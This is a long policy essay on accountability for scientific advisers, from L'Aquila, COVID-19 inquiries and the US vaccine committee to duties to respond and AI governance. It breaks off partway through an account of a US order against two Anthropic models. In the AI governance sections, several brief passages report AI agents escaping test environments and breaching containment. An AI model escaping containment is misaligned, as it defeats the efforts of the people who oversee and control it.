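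The Coronavirus Commission judged each party on its own conduct and on what it knew or should have known at the time. It held the agency's former Director-General responsible for recommending measures that were too limited and too late. It held the government responsible for accepting the agency's assessments "largely uncritically" and failing to order a change of course. It concluded that the government "cannot avoid ultimate responsibility" for the limited early measures and their possible consequences. The Local's *What's the coronavirus commission?* shows that the commission had reached a similar conclusion about care for older people in its first report, where it also blamed previous governments.

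This is close to the view that advisers should answer for their advice and ministers for what they do with it. The Director-General was criticised even though ministers made the final decisions, and ministers could not avoid criticism by blaming the Director-General. The Coronavirus Commission also objected to making one person responsible for the agency's assessments, and said the government should have sought other scientific opinions. The International AI Safety Report's reliance on its Chair carries the same risk.

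Sweden's Coronavirus Commission also did not judge the decisions only by their outcomes. Sweden had one of Europe's lowest rates of excess mortality over 2020 and 2021, and the commission considered the country's reliance on voluntary measures "fundamentally correct". But it criticised the slow start in spring 2020, when Sweden's death rate was at times among the highest in Europe.

It wrote that in a democracy citizens can call their government to account, but not a government agency. A government or parliament can question an agency, so this is too strong if it means that nobody can. But voters cannot remove an agency's head. As Euronews (2022) noted, the criticism came out in an election year, so voters could at least respond to the government's part in it.

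### How politicians elsewhere used their experts

Political leaders in Australia and Canada, as well as the UK, used the phrase "following the science". In *Public Health Decision-making is More Than Just "Following the Science"*, MacAulay, Fafard and colleagues summarise their 2023 study of how leaders in the three countries used it. They analysed reports in major national newspapers from March to September 2020 on issues such as border closures, masks, school closures and the cancellation of large events.

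Researchers who studied the phrase "following the science" found that politicians commonly used it to distance themselves from contentious decisions, and sometimes to delay them. Writing in The Conversation, members of the team distinguished between politicians who attributed a decision to "the science", which nobody can question in parliament, and those who attributed it to a named official such as a chief medical officer. Naming officials did them more damage, since they had no power to make the decision but could lose their credibility if it failed. Two of the researchers, Fafard and Cassola, argue in *Just following the science* that politicians first used scientific advice to justify their policies and later used it as a shield against criticism.

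The study found the pattern in more than one government, but newspapers tend to quote politicians at their most evasive. Because the researchers looked for cases where leaders invoked the science, their results do not show how often the same leaders accepted responsibility. They also did not measure whom the public blamed, so their warning about damage to public trust is plausible but untested.

*Blame avoidance in hard times* (Hinterleitner, Honegger and Sager, 2022) examines seven press conferences held between March and December 2020 by the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government. It identifies 172 statements that shifted blame by making someone else responsible for a bad outcome or a possible future one. On 16 March, the Council took emergency powers from the cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, and it later returned many of those powers. The table shows how the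 targets of blame changed.

| Target | Before emergency powers | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantons | 14 (52%) | 41 (44%) | 35 (67%) |
| Citizens | 9 (33%) | 41 (44%) | 15 (29%) |
| Experts | 4 (15%) | 11 (12%) | 2 (4%) |

Hinterleitner and colleagues had expected governments to blame lower levels of government before citizens or experts, because citizens can punish ministers at elections and experts often have better reputations than politicians. When the Council took over the cantons' powers, it could no longer blame the cantons as convincingly, and it blamed citizens more often and more openly. Experts' share of the blame should also have risen, but it fell slightly. However, the first period contains only one press conference, and one fewer statement about experts there would have reduced that period's share to 11.5% and eliminated the fall.

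They also defined blame broadly. They counted a minister's statement that the Council had relied on experts for all its decisions about masks as shifting responsibility for anything that might go wrong later. The minister could also have been simply describing how the Council worked. After the emergency, the Council was much clearer about its role and said that "the experts don't decide on measures, we do".

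The Swiss results come from one country with unusually strong regional governments. If the pattern holds elsewhere, scientific advisers are most exposed to blame when a government can't shift it to a lower level of government. That could easily happen with AI, since few regional governments have any say in how companies train or release their models. A national government under pressure would probably blame the companies first, but it might also blame a panel whose warnings had been vague.

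## Inquiries, prosecutions and public backlash against advisers

When a policy ends in disaster, its advisers may face a criminal court, a panel of reviewers, a politician who can dismiss them or an angry public. Some of these judge each adviser's own conduct very carefully, while others hardly try to.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

Small earthquakes began to shake L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, in October 2008, and there were more than 100 in March 2009. Cracks appeared in buildings. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician, alarmed residents by predicting large earthquakes from radon gas emissions, a method that seismologists do not accept. On 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks, and a tremor of about magnitude 4 struck that afternoon.

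Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, then telephoned a regional councillor, Daniela Stati. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019) quote the call from the trial papers in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*. Bertolaso was angry that the office had ruled out further earthquakes, but he told Stati that he was sending the country's best seismologists to L'Aquila as "more of a media move", to reassure people. He also told her they would say that a hundred small tremors release energy and so prevent a big one.

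The experts met for an hour on the evening of 31 March as the Major Risks Committee, an official advisory panel. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that the tremors were unlikely to get stronger. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, said that L'Aquila would have a large earthquake sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. Nobody asked the regional officials in the room whether they had a plan. Stati thanked the scientists for statements that would let her reassure the public.

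Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, gave a television interview that day before the panel met. He said the scientific community had confirmed that the situation was favourable because the tremors were discharging energy, and he suggested that people drink a glass of the local red wine instead of worrying. The media broadcast this interview rather than the press conference that followed the meeting, so his remarks reached the public as the panel's conclusions.

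At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. The formal minutes of the meeting carry the same date.

In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. That was two years more than the prosecutor had requested, according to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*. As Cartlidge (2015) explains in *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*, Billi held that they had neglected their legal duty to analyse the risk properly, and that their superficial analysis had persuaded people to stay indoors on the night of the earthquake. The verdict caused an outcry among scientists, and many people wrongly thought Billi had punished the experts for failing to predict the earthquake.

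Three appeal judges acquitted the scientists in November 2014. They called Billi's reasoning "uncertain and fallacious" and thought he should have examined the scientific content of what the experts said. They found a proven link between an expert's words and some victims' actions only in De Bernardinis's case, according to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*. They upheld his conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths covered by the charges and reduced his sentence to two years. Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction in November 2015, and another court acquitted Bertolaso in 2016.

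The higher courts judged each party on its own conduct, as Sweden's Coronavirus Commission later did. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, the appeals prosecutor, Romolo Como, complained that the appeal verdict put "all the blame on De Bernardinis and the civil protection". He was partly right, because none of the experts objected when someone at the meeting suggested that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely, an idea most scientists reject. Another prosecutor, at the Supreme Court, replied that the experts' message was "neutral" and should have made De Bernardinis more cautious.

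Many seismologists think that a series of tremors can raise the risk of a large earthquake, so the tremors were not obviously neutral. Suppose the normal chance of a large earthquake in a given week is 1 in 100,000, and the tremors raise it to 1 in 1,000. The danger is a hundred times greater, but there is still a 99.9% chance that no large earthquake will happen that week. If a panel had given both figures, a family in a cracked house could have used them to decide where to sleep.

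The trial also established that Barberi and another of the scientists, Mauro Dolce, had telephoned Bertolaso that night to tell him that the meeting "went as instructed". Imperiale and Vanclay think this suggests the meeting was a political stunt performed by "stooges". That description is too harsh on the discussion, since Barberi's remark about weak buildings was correct and hardly reassuring. But at least two of the experts seem to have known what the meeting was for. A commentary on the website Understanding Uncertainty concluded that advisers owe a duty to society and should not adopt the aims of the agency that asks for their help.

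Maurizio Cora, who lost his wife and two daughters, was not satisfied with the acquittal. He thought all seven men were guilty because they had not told people there was a risk. Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, considered the verdict appropriate but warned her colleagues not to treat it as a vindication, because scientists have to take responsibility for how their information reaches people.

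The convictions had effects long before the acquittals. Luciano Maiani, the physicist who then led the Major Risks Committee, resigned the day after the 2012 verdict, along with other senior members. Three months later, the authorities passed on a warning of possible strong shocks in Garfagnana, a district of Tuscany, and thousands of people spent a winter night outdoors. No large earthquake came. This false alarm alone doesn't prove that fear of prosecution prompted the warning, but the earlier model of warnings would predict that such fear makes advisers quicker to warn.

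### The Bergamo investigation

After COVID-19, Italian prosecutors investigated decision-makers as well as their advisers. Bergamo, a province in Lombardy, had one of the deadliest early outbreaks in Europe. The government had sealed off several towns elsewhere in northern Italy in February 2020, and on 3 March its scientific committee proposed doing the same for two towns in the province, Alzano Lombardo and Nembro. The government instead closed the whole of Lombardy on 8 March.

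In March 2023, after a three-year investigation, prosecutors named about 20 suspects. They included the former prime minister Giuseppe Conte, the former health minister Roberto Speranza, Lombardy's president Attilio Fontana and Silvio Brusaferro, who led the national health institute and sat on the scientific committee. The prosecutors relied on Andrea Crisanti, a microbiologist, who estimated that closing off the area on 27 February would have prevented 4,148 deaths.

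A special court for ministers in Brescia dismissed the case against Conte and Speranza that June, and later the case against Fontana and the advisers. The court treated Crisanti's estimate of 4,148 avoidable deaths as theoretical, and found no proof that any of the 57 dead people named in the charges would have survived.

Prosecutors who rely on epidemiology will nearly always struggle to prove that a decision caused an individual death. Even if an earlier closure would have saved two out of every three victims, a prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular victim would have lived. The appeal judges in L'Aquila could connect De Bernardinis to individual deaths only because relatives testified about what his words had led people to do.

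The advisers in Bergamo had a further defence, because they had proposed the closure five days before the government acted. Prosecutors still kept some of them under suspicion alongside the ministers. A dated record of the advice helped the advisers more than any general promise of protection would have.

The law has since become less favourable to officials. Courts had generally held that failing to act could not amount to the crime of negligently causing an epidemic, but in 2025 Italy's Supreme Court ruled that it can.

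### Leaked emails and a wrong date

Reviews of climate scientists, by contrast, mostly examined procedures. In November 2009, a few weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, somebody published more than 1,000 emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. Critics seized on a 1999 message in which Phil Jones, later the unit's director, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". In a 2004 email, he wrote that he and a colleague would "somehow" keep two papers out of the next IPCC report.

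The "decline" was in temperatures inferred from some tree rings, not in measured temperatures. These tree rings track temperature well in earlier periods but stop doing so after about 1960, and Jones had replaced the later part of their record with thermometer readings in a graph. The IPCC report did discuss the two papers he disliked.

The university commissioned a review from Muir Russell, a former civil servant. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (2010) concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. It also found that the graph was misleading, because Jones had not clearly explained what he had done, and that the unit had repeatedly failed to be open with people who asked for data. The UK's information regulator found that the university had mishandled such requests, but the time limit for a prosecution had passed. Jones, who had stepped aside during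 the investigation, returned to a research post. He had received death threats and said he had considered suicide. The police never identified who took the emails.

While those inquiries were under way, critics found a real error in the IPCC's 2007 assessment. The volume on impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 or sooner. Glaciers that size could not melt so fast. The date came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine interview. When an Indian government paper questioned claims of rapid melting, Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and expressed regret.

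Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, published *Climate Change Assessments* that August and judged the assessment process successful overall. It found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication and that the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. It also criticised authors for expressing high confidence in statements too vague to be proved wrong.

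The IPCC adopted many but not all of the recommendations by the end of 2011. It created an executive committee to act between meetings of governments, wrote its first conflict-of-interest policy, tightened its guidance on confidence language and on sources outside academic journals, and agreed a procedure for correcting errors. Shapiro's committee had also suggested that a chair serve for only one assessment, but Pachauri, who had already led one, stayed on for most of the next.

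The review changed how the IPCC produces reports but had little effect on the individuals involved. That seems about right for an honest mistake that several people could have caught, but it would have been too lenient if somebody had invented the date. The review began only after outsiders had found the error, more than two years after publication. A panel on AI would need to correct a claim about current systems sooner than that.

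### Dismissing a whole committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. It makes recommendations to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that help determine which vaccines insurers and public health programmes cover. On 9 June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members.

Kennedy said he wanted to restore public trust. In a Wall Street Journal article, he described the committee as full of conflicts of interest and "little more than a rubber stamp" for vaccines. His department added a reason that concerned control of the committee rather than wrongdoing by its members, saying that without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

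The share of committee members reporting a conflict of interest fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, according to a research letter by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA (2025). Kennedy could have removed only the members with conflicts, but he dismissed all 17 without a hearing.

The new committee soon reversed some of its predecessor's advice. In September 2025, it voted to replace the routine recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines with individual decisions by patients and doctors. In December, it voted 8 to 3 to do much the same for hepatitis B vaccination of newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus. In January 2026, the CDC's acting director cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

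In a lawsuit brought by the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups, District Judge Brian Murphy ruled on 16 March 2026 that both the new membership and the January changes probably broke the law. Murphy wrote in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the government had replaced the members without any of the "rigorous screening" that had been normal for decades. He suspended the committee's votes, the shorter list of childhood vaccines and the appointments of 13 of the 15 new members. According to History of Vaccines, an educational website, he found that only about six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines.

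Murphy mainly asked whether the government had followed the procedures for choosing and using advisers, including the legal requirement for balanced committees. He did not have to decide whether the advice was scientifically right. Judges are better equipped to review procedure than to assess the benefits of a vaccine.

His order stopped the government from using a badly chosen panel but did not provide a good replacement. In their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the government's lawyers complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The government appealed only against the block on appointments. At a hearing on 6 October, the chief appeal judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's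 vaccine panel appointments* that the committee had not met since Murphy's ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government argued that it could not simply appoint other people, because the court might block them too.

Congress has mostly held hearings. In September 2025, Susan Monarez, whom the administration had recently removed as CDC director, told senators that Kennedy had demanded she promise in advance to approve the new committee's recommendations. Kennedy denied it. If her account is accurate, he wanted the CDC director to rubber-stamp the committee's recommendations, which is similar to his earlier accusation that the old committee rubber-stamped vaccines.

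He also pressured advisers outside the government. When the AAP published its own vaccine recommendations in August 2025, he wrote that advice differing from the CDC's official list was "not shielded from liability" under the federal law on vaccine injuries.

### Fauci and the Senate

Anthony Fauci, who directed the US infectious disease institute for nearly 40 years and advised presidents during the pandemic, appeared before a Senate committee on 29 July 2026. He made a statement and then refused to answer questions, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. On 6 August, the committee voted to hold him in contempt of Congress, as Mogensen reported in *U.S. lawmakers vote to hold Anthony Fauci in contempt of Congress*. Its chairman, Rand Paul, referred the case to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors had not charged Fauci by October, when Battiston and Sitia (2026) discussed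 the case in *Fauci in the jaws of a new inquisition*.

The Senate had good reasons to question Anthony Fauci. Besides advising on the pandemic, he ran an agency that funded research, including some work at a laboratory in Wuhan through an intermediary. He should answer for those grants as a decision-maker. However, elected officials and local authorities decided on lockdowns and school closures. Senator Rand Paul had also called for Fauci to be "behind bars" before hearing from him.

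President Biden's advance pardon of Fauci made the hearing less useful. It covered any federal crimes connected with his public service between 2014 and January 2025. Battiston and Sitia point out that it did not cover state crimes or anything he said later, so new testimony could still have put him at risk. The pardon protected him from punishment for past conduct without giving the senators any answers. A promise that prosecutors would not use his testimony against him might have been better for both sides.

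Battiston and Sitia argue that experts will refuse to serve if a later government can treat every corrected hypothesis as evidence of a crime. This is plausible, and the resignations after the L'Aquila verdict support it, but nobody has measured how many experts have declined. They also contrast Fauci's treatment with that of Anders Tegnell in Sweden and Christian Drosten in Germany, who were heavily criticized but not publicly accused of crimes. The Bergamo case in Italy, where Battiston and Sitia both work, would have been a closer comparison.

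### The dissenters' case

Some critics think the advisers who most deserved scrutiny were those who kept others out of the debate. In October 2020, the epidemiologists and health researchers Martin Kulldorff, Sunetra Gupta and Jay Bhattacharya published the Great Barrington Declaration. They argued that lockdowns were causing great harm, including missed cancer screening, fewer childhood vaccinations and lost schooling, and that the poor suffered most. They proposed "focused protection", under which people at low risk would live normally and build up immunity through infection, while society shielded the old and the sick.

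Four days later, Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote to Fauci that the proposal by "three fringe epidemiologists" needed a "quick and devastating published take down". The three scientists took this as evidence that officials wanted to discredit them instead of debating them. They also complained that social media companies had restricted their posts under government pressure. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff joined a lawsuit over this, but in 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the government had acted improperly.

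Other scientists had serious objections to the plan itself. The John Snow Memorandum, a letter published in The Lancet that October, argued that no country could isolate such a large share of its population and that immunity after infection might not last. The number of deaths would depend on how well shielding worked. In a country of 67 million people where one-fifth are vulnerable and 2% of vulnerable people die if infected, about 54,000 of them would die if shielding kept 80% from catching the virus. If it protected only half, about 134,000 would die. The declaration gave examples of possible measures, such as delivering groceries to older people, but no evidence that they would achieve 80% protection. Vaccines also became available two months later, so postponing an infection might prevent it altogether.

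A rebuttal is not censorship, and the declaration's three authors had access to senior people in government. They met the US health secretary the day after they published it, and Gupta had spoken to Boris Johnson in September. But Collins ran an agency that funds a large part of American medical research. A young scientist who depended on its grants could reasonably have concluded that agreeing with the declaration was unwise, even if Collins never intended that.

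*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, makes a broader version of this criticism. Macedo and Lee do not dispute that the virus was dangerous. They point out that, in plans written before 2020, pandemic planners doubted that measures such as border closures and long school closures would do much good, and warned of the harm they could cause. They argue that officials then adopted the measures with little attention to this harm, and that universities and the press treated people who raised it as immoral or ignorant. They also find that states led by Democrats kept restrictions for longer than states led by Republicans, but did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines arrived.

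The comparison of states is weaker than it looks. New York had a huge outbreak before almost anyone in America had locked down, and people in states with few rules often stayed at home anyway. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the research in *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2023) and found that distancing and limits on gatherings generally reduced transmission, especially in combination. But it did not weigh the benefits against the social and economic costs, which were Macedo and Lee's main concern. The UK inquiry's evidence about the missing economic analysis supports them on the costs.

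The dissenters have since gained power. Kulldorff served on Kennedy's new vaccine committee for a time. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH, and in February 2026 the administration also made him acting director of the CDC. He should now give his critics the hearing he believes Collins denied him.

### Threats and trust

Many scientists who spoke about COVID-19 in public received abuse. Bianca Nogrady's *'I hope you die'* (2021) reported a survey by the journal Nature of 321 scientists, mostly in rich countries, who had talked to the media about the pandemic. About 15% had received death threats, and 22% threats of physical or sexual violence. For *In the line of fire* (2022), Cathleen O'Grady and the journal Science contacted 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19. Of the 510 who replied, 38% reported at least one kind of attack, from insults to death threats.

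Neither survey shows how common threats were among scientists in general, because people who had suffered abuse had more reason to reply. In the Science survey, 38% of the 510 respondents, about 194 people, reported attacks. If nobody who ignored the survey had been attacked, the rate among everyone contacted would be only 2%. The true rate is probably between 2% and 38%.

Even a low rate can include very serious cases. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of England's deputy chief medical officers, told the UK inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats. He worried that such experiences would discourage others from taking similar roles. Hallett condemned such threats but called ordinary criticism of advisers "understandable and perfectly acceptable".

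Surveys do not show a general collapse of trust in scientists that would explain the abuse. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, regularly asks several thousand American adults how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table gives the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Each party's figure includes people who lean towards it.

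| Date | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 87 | 91 | 85 |
| October 2023 | 73 | 86 | 61 |
| October 2024 | 76 | 88 | 66 |

Overall confidence was 77% in results published in January 2026, ten points lower than in April 2020 but almost the same as the 76% Pew found in 2016. Confidence rose before the pandemic, peaked in its first months and then fell.

In October 2024 the partisan gap in confidence was still 22 points, up from six in April 2020. Over that period, confidence fell by three points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans. If the two groups were the same size, Republicans would account for about 86% of their combined decline. These figures don't explain why this happened. Republicans might have been reacting to the advice, the restrictions or what their own politicians told them about both.

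The American pattern is not universal. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people, mostly in late 2022 and 2023, for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People on the political right trusted scientists less in several Western countries, but in some other countries people on the left did. The study has no comparable figures from before the pandemic, so it can't show whether trust fell.

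Kennedy said he replaced the vaccine committee to restore public trust. When distrust is mostly partisan, appointing advisers one party prefers may just shift the distrust to the other party.

### Liability or protection

For most failures of advice, a UK-style public inquiry is a better way to establish what happened than a criminal trial. Without the L'Aquila trial, the public might never have learned of Bertolaso's instructions or the calls after the meeting. But the final verdict came more than six years after the earthquake, and the threat of prison gives everyone a reason to say as little as possible. A UK public inquiry can also compel witnesses and documents, and the law forbids it to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

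Complete immunity would go too far. Advisers who invent data, hide payments or lie to the public should face the same law as anyone else. Those who make honest mistakes should have to explain them, and may deserve to lose their positions, but should not go to prison. Officials who speak for a panel should answer for their own words, as De Bernardinis did.

Hallett's fifth recommendation was that governments write standard terms of appointment for members of scientific advisory groups. The terms would state each person's role, the extent of their responsibility and the time involved. They would provide for payment when the work takes people away from their jobs, and offer support services and advice on personal and online security, with a procedure for escalating particular concerns.

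The UK Government replied in March 2026 that people who join SAGE already receive a document on their responsibilities, wellbeing services and security. It promised to review the terms by 2027 and to write guidance on when universities, companies and other employers can claim compensation for staff who spend a lot of time on SAGE. Compensating employers might not help retired or self-employed experts. Neither the recommendation nor the reply mentions legal costs, which an adviser facing an investigation like Bergamo's might most need help with.

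The clause on the extent of members' responsibility deserves the most attention because it could settle in advance what they have to answer for. For example, it could make members responsible for the accuracy of their advice and for declaring their interests, but not for the government's decision or for how a minister describes the advice on television.

Members of the UN AI Panel may have stronger legal protection. Under a 1946 convention, "experts on missions" for the United Nations cannot face legal proceedings over what they say or write in the course of their work, although the Secretary-General can waive this immunity. If the panel's members have that status, a prosecutor could not easily bring a L'Aquila-style case against them. The UN could state publicly whether members have this status and when the Secretary-General would waive their immunity.

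Immunity would not stop others from misrepresenting the panel. A minister or an AI company might announce that the UN's experts consider a new system safe when the panel has only reported that the evidence is unclear. In L'Aquila, the scientists had six days before the earthquake to contradict a television interview in which an official agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. The panel's rules could require the co-chairs to publish a correction within a day.

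## Rules that make a decision-maker answer the advice

A prompt correction can stop a minister from misquoting a panel, but not from ignoring it. The usual remedy for that is a duty to respond, which requires a decision-maker to reply publicly to advice by a deadline and give reasons for departing from it. Such duties have existed for years in transport safety and British climate policy, but mostly not for advice from AI panels.

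### Who has to reply to AI panels today

No government has to reply to the UN AI Panel. When the panel released its preliminary report, Guterres said the report was going "to every government" and told governments not to wait, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He did not ask them for a reply or set a deadline for one.

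The panel presented its findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. IISD's summary of the meeting lists four priorities that Guterres set out (safety, red lines, capacity and transparency) and reports a general wish for science-based collaboration. It does not mention any government accepting or rejecting a finding.

By early October, Finland and Norway had launched an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries had signed it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The EU backed the idea despite American resistance. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel's work may have influenced some of these decisions, since its September brief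 covered one of the same incidents. But outsiders cannot tell, because no government had to state which findings had persuaded it.

The EU's scientific panel has a more definite recipient for its advice, the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. One such condition is the amount of computation used in training. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the model's provider.

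*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to approve an alert. With 60 members, that means 31 votes, however many people take part. If 20 members didn't vote, 31 of the remaining 40 would have to agree, which is more than three-quarters. The panel could ease this requirement in its own rules of procedure, for example by counting silence as consent.

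The AI Office must then evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks whether to act. The two-week period starts only when the alert is complete, and the Office can stop it by asking for more information. If the Office acts, it can demand documents, evaluate the model or ask the company to take measures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Office can also close the alert without taking any of these steps.

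The regulation does not require the Office to explain why it closed an alert, even to the panel. This looks like an oversight, because the same regulation requires reasons when the Office refuses the panel's request for information from a company. Alerts are also not on the list of documents that the panel's secretariat must publish. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a simple majority instead of the draft's higher threshold, and for a public summary of each decision on an alert. The final regulation includes the simple majority but not the public summary.

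Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor AI models from August 2025 until its full enforcement powers began a year later. However, the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months.

The panel has since helped less formally. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, it contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes this work, does not mention a qualified alert. The panel may never have sent one, but this is hard to confirm because nobody has to publish alerts.

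The extent of the Commission's powers is also unclear. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If it does not, the Commission could do little about even a well-founded alert from the panel.

### Duties to respond in climate and transport

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 created what is now the Climate Change Committee, an independent panel that advises on cutting emissions. The committee must report to Parliament on the country's progress by 30 June each year, and the government must reply to its points by 15 October. Ministers must also get the committee's advice before they set a carbon budget, the legal limit on emissions over a five-year period. If they set the budget at a different level from the one the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons.

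Governments set each of the first six carbon budgets at essentially the level the committee had recommended, but they were much slower to adopt the policies needed to meet those budgets. In 2019, the committee reported that the government had fully delivered only one of the 25 main actions it had called for the year before, and that ten had not made even partial progress. So the duty to explain worked well for a single number that ministers had to put into law, but poorly for a long list of actions spread across departments.

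Courts can also enforce duties under the Act. In July 2022, the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget, but the government had not told Parliament about the shortfall. The minister who approved the strategy had not seen how much each policy would contribute. The court rejected the replacement plan in 2024. These cases concerned the Act's planning and reporting duties, not replies to the committee, but they suggest how a court could check a minister's reasoning without choosing the policy.

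In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to adopt them. When it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the law gives the Secretary 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. An acceptance must include a timetable, and a refusal must include detailed reasons. The board publishes the replies and grades them as acceptable or unacceptable.

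The board counts about four in five of its closed recommendations as having led to acceptable action. That is impressive for a body with no power to regulate, although it judges its own success and many of its recommendations are narrow technical fixes. Expensive recommendations can take much longer. After a fatal train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board urged railways to install automatic systems that stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The duty to respond kept the recommendation under consideration, but for decades it did not make anyone pay for the equipment.

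| Advice | Who must reply | Deadline | Must they give reasons? | Is the reply public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel report | Nobody | None | No | Not applicable |
| EU qualified alert | AI Office | Two weeks from a complete alert | No | Not necessarily |
| UK climate progress report | UK government | 15 October | Yes, it must answer the committee's points | Yes |
| US transport safety recommendation | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Yes, for any refusal | Yes |

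The EU panel has the shortest deadline in the table, but the AI Office could meet it by closing every alert without explanation. A sentence in the regulation requiring the Office to publish its reasons, with trade secrets removed, would fix most of this problem.

### California's year of advice

A government can also respond well without any duty to do so. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and be able to shut the models down. The state constitution requires a governor who vetoes a bill to return it with objections. Newsom wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting, and could give the public a false sense of security.

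He also asked a group of experts to help find a better approach. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the work. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The report favoured more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting incidents and assessment by outside parties, but it did not support or oppose any bill.

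State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, revised a new bill, SB 53, to reflect the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto and 15 weeks after the report. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require outside audits.

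This is a good example of advice reaching someone who could use it. The governor had asked for the report, a legislator had a bill ready, and anyone could compare the report with the law. The weak spot is that the law left out mandatory outside assessment, departing from the experts' report. There may have been a sensible reason, such as cost or a shortage of qualified auditors, but nobody had to give one, and nobody officially did. By contrast, the veto came with official reasons because the constitution required them.

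California's success also depended on timing. Newsom had publicly promised to work on a better law, so he would have looked foolish if he had ignored his own experts. A panel that reports to a new minister who never asked for it can't count on that pressure.

### The order to disable two models

Nine months later, a named US official restricted two AI models without any published advice. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been public for three days. The company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, and it reportedly had 90 minutes to do so, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*.

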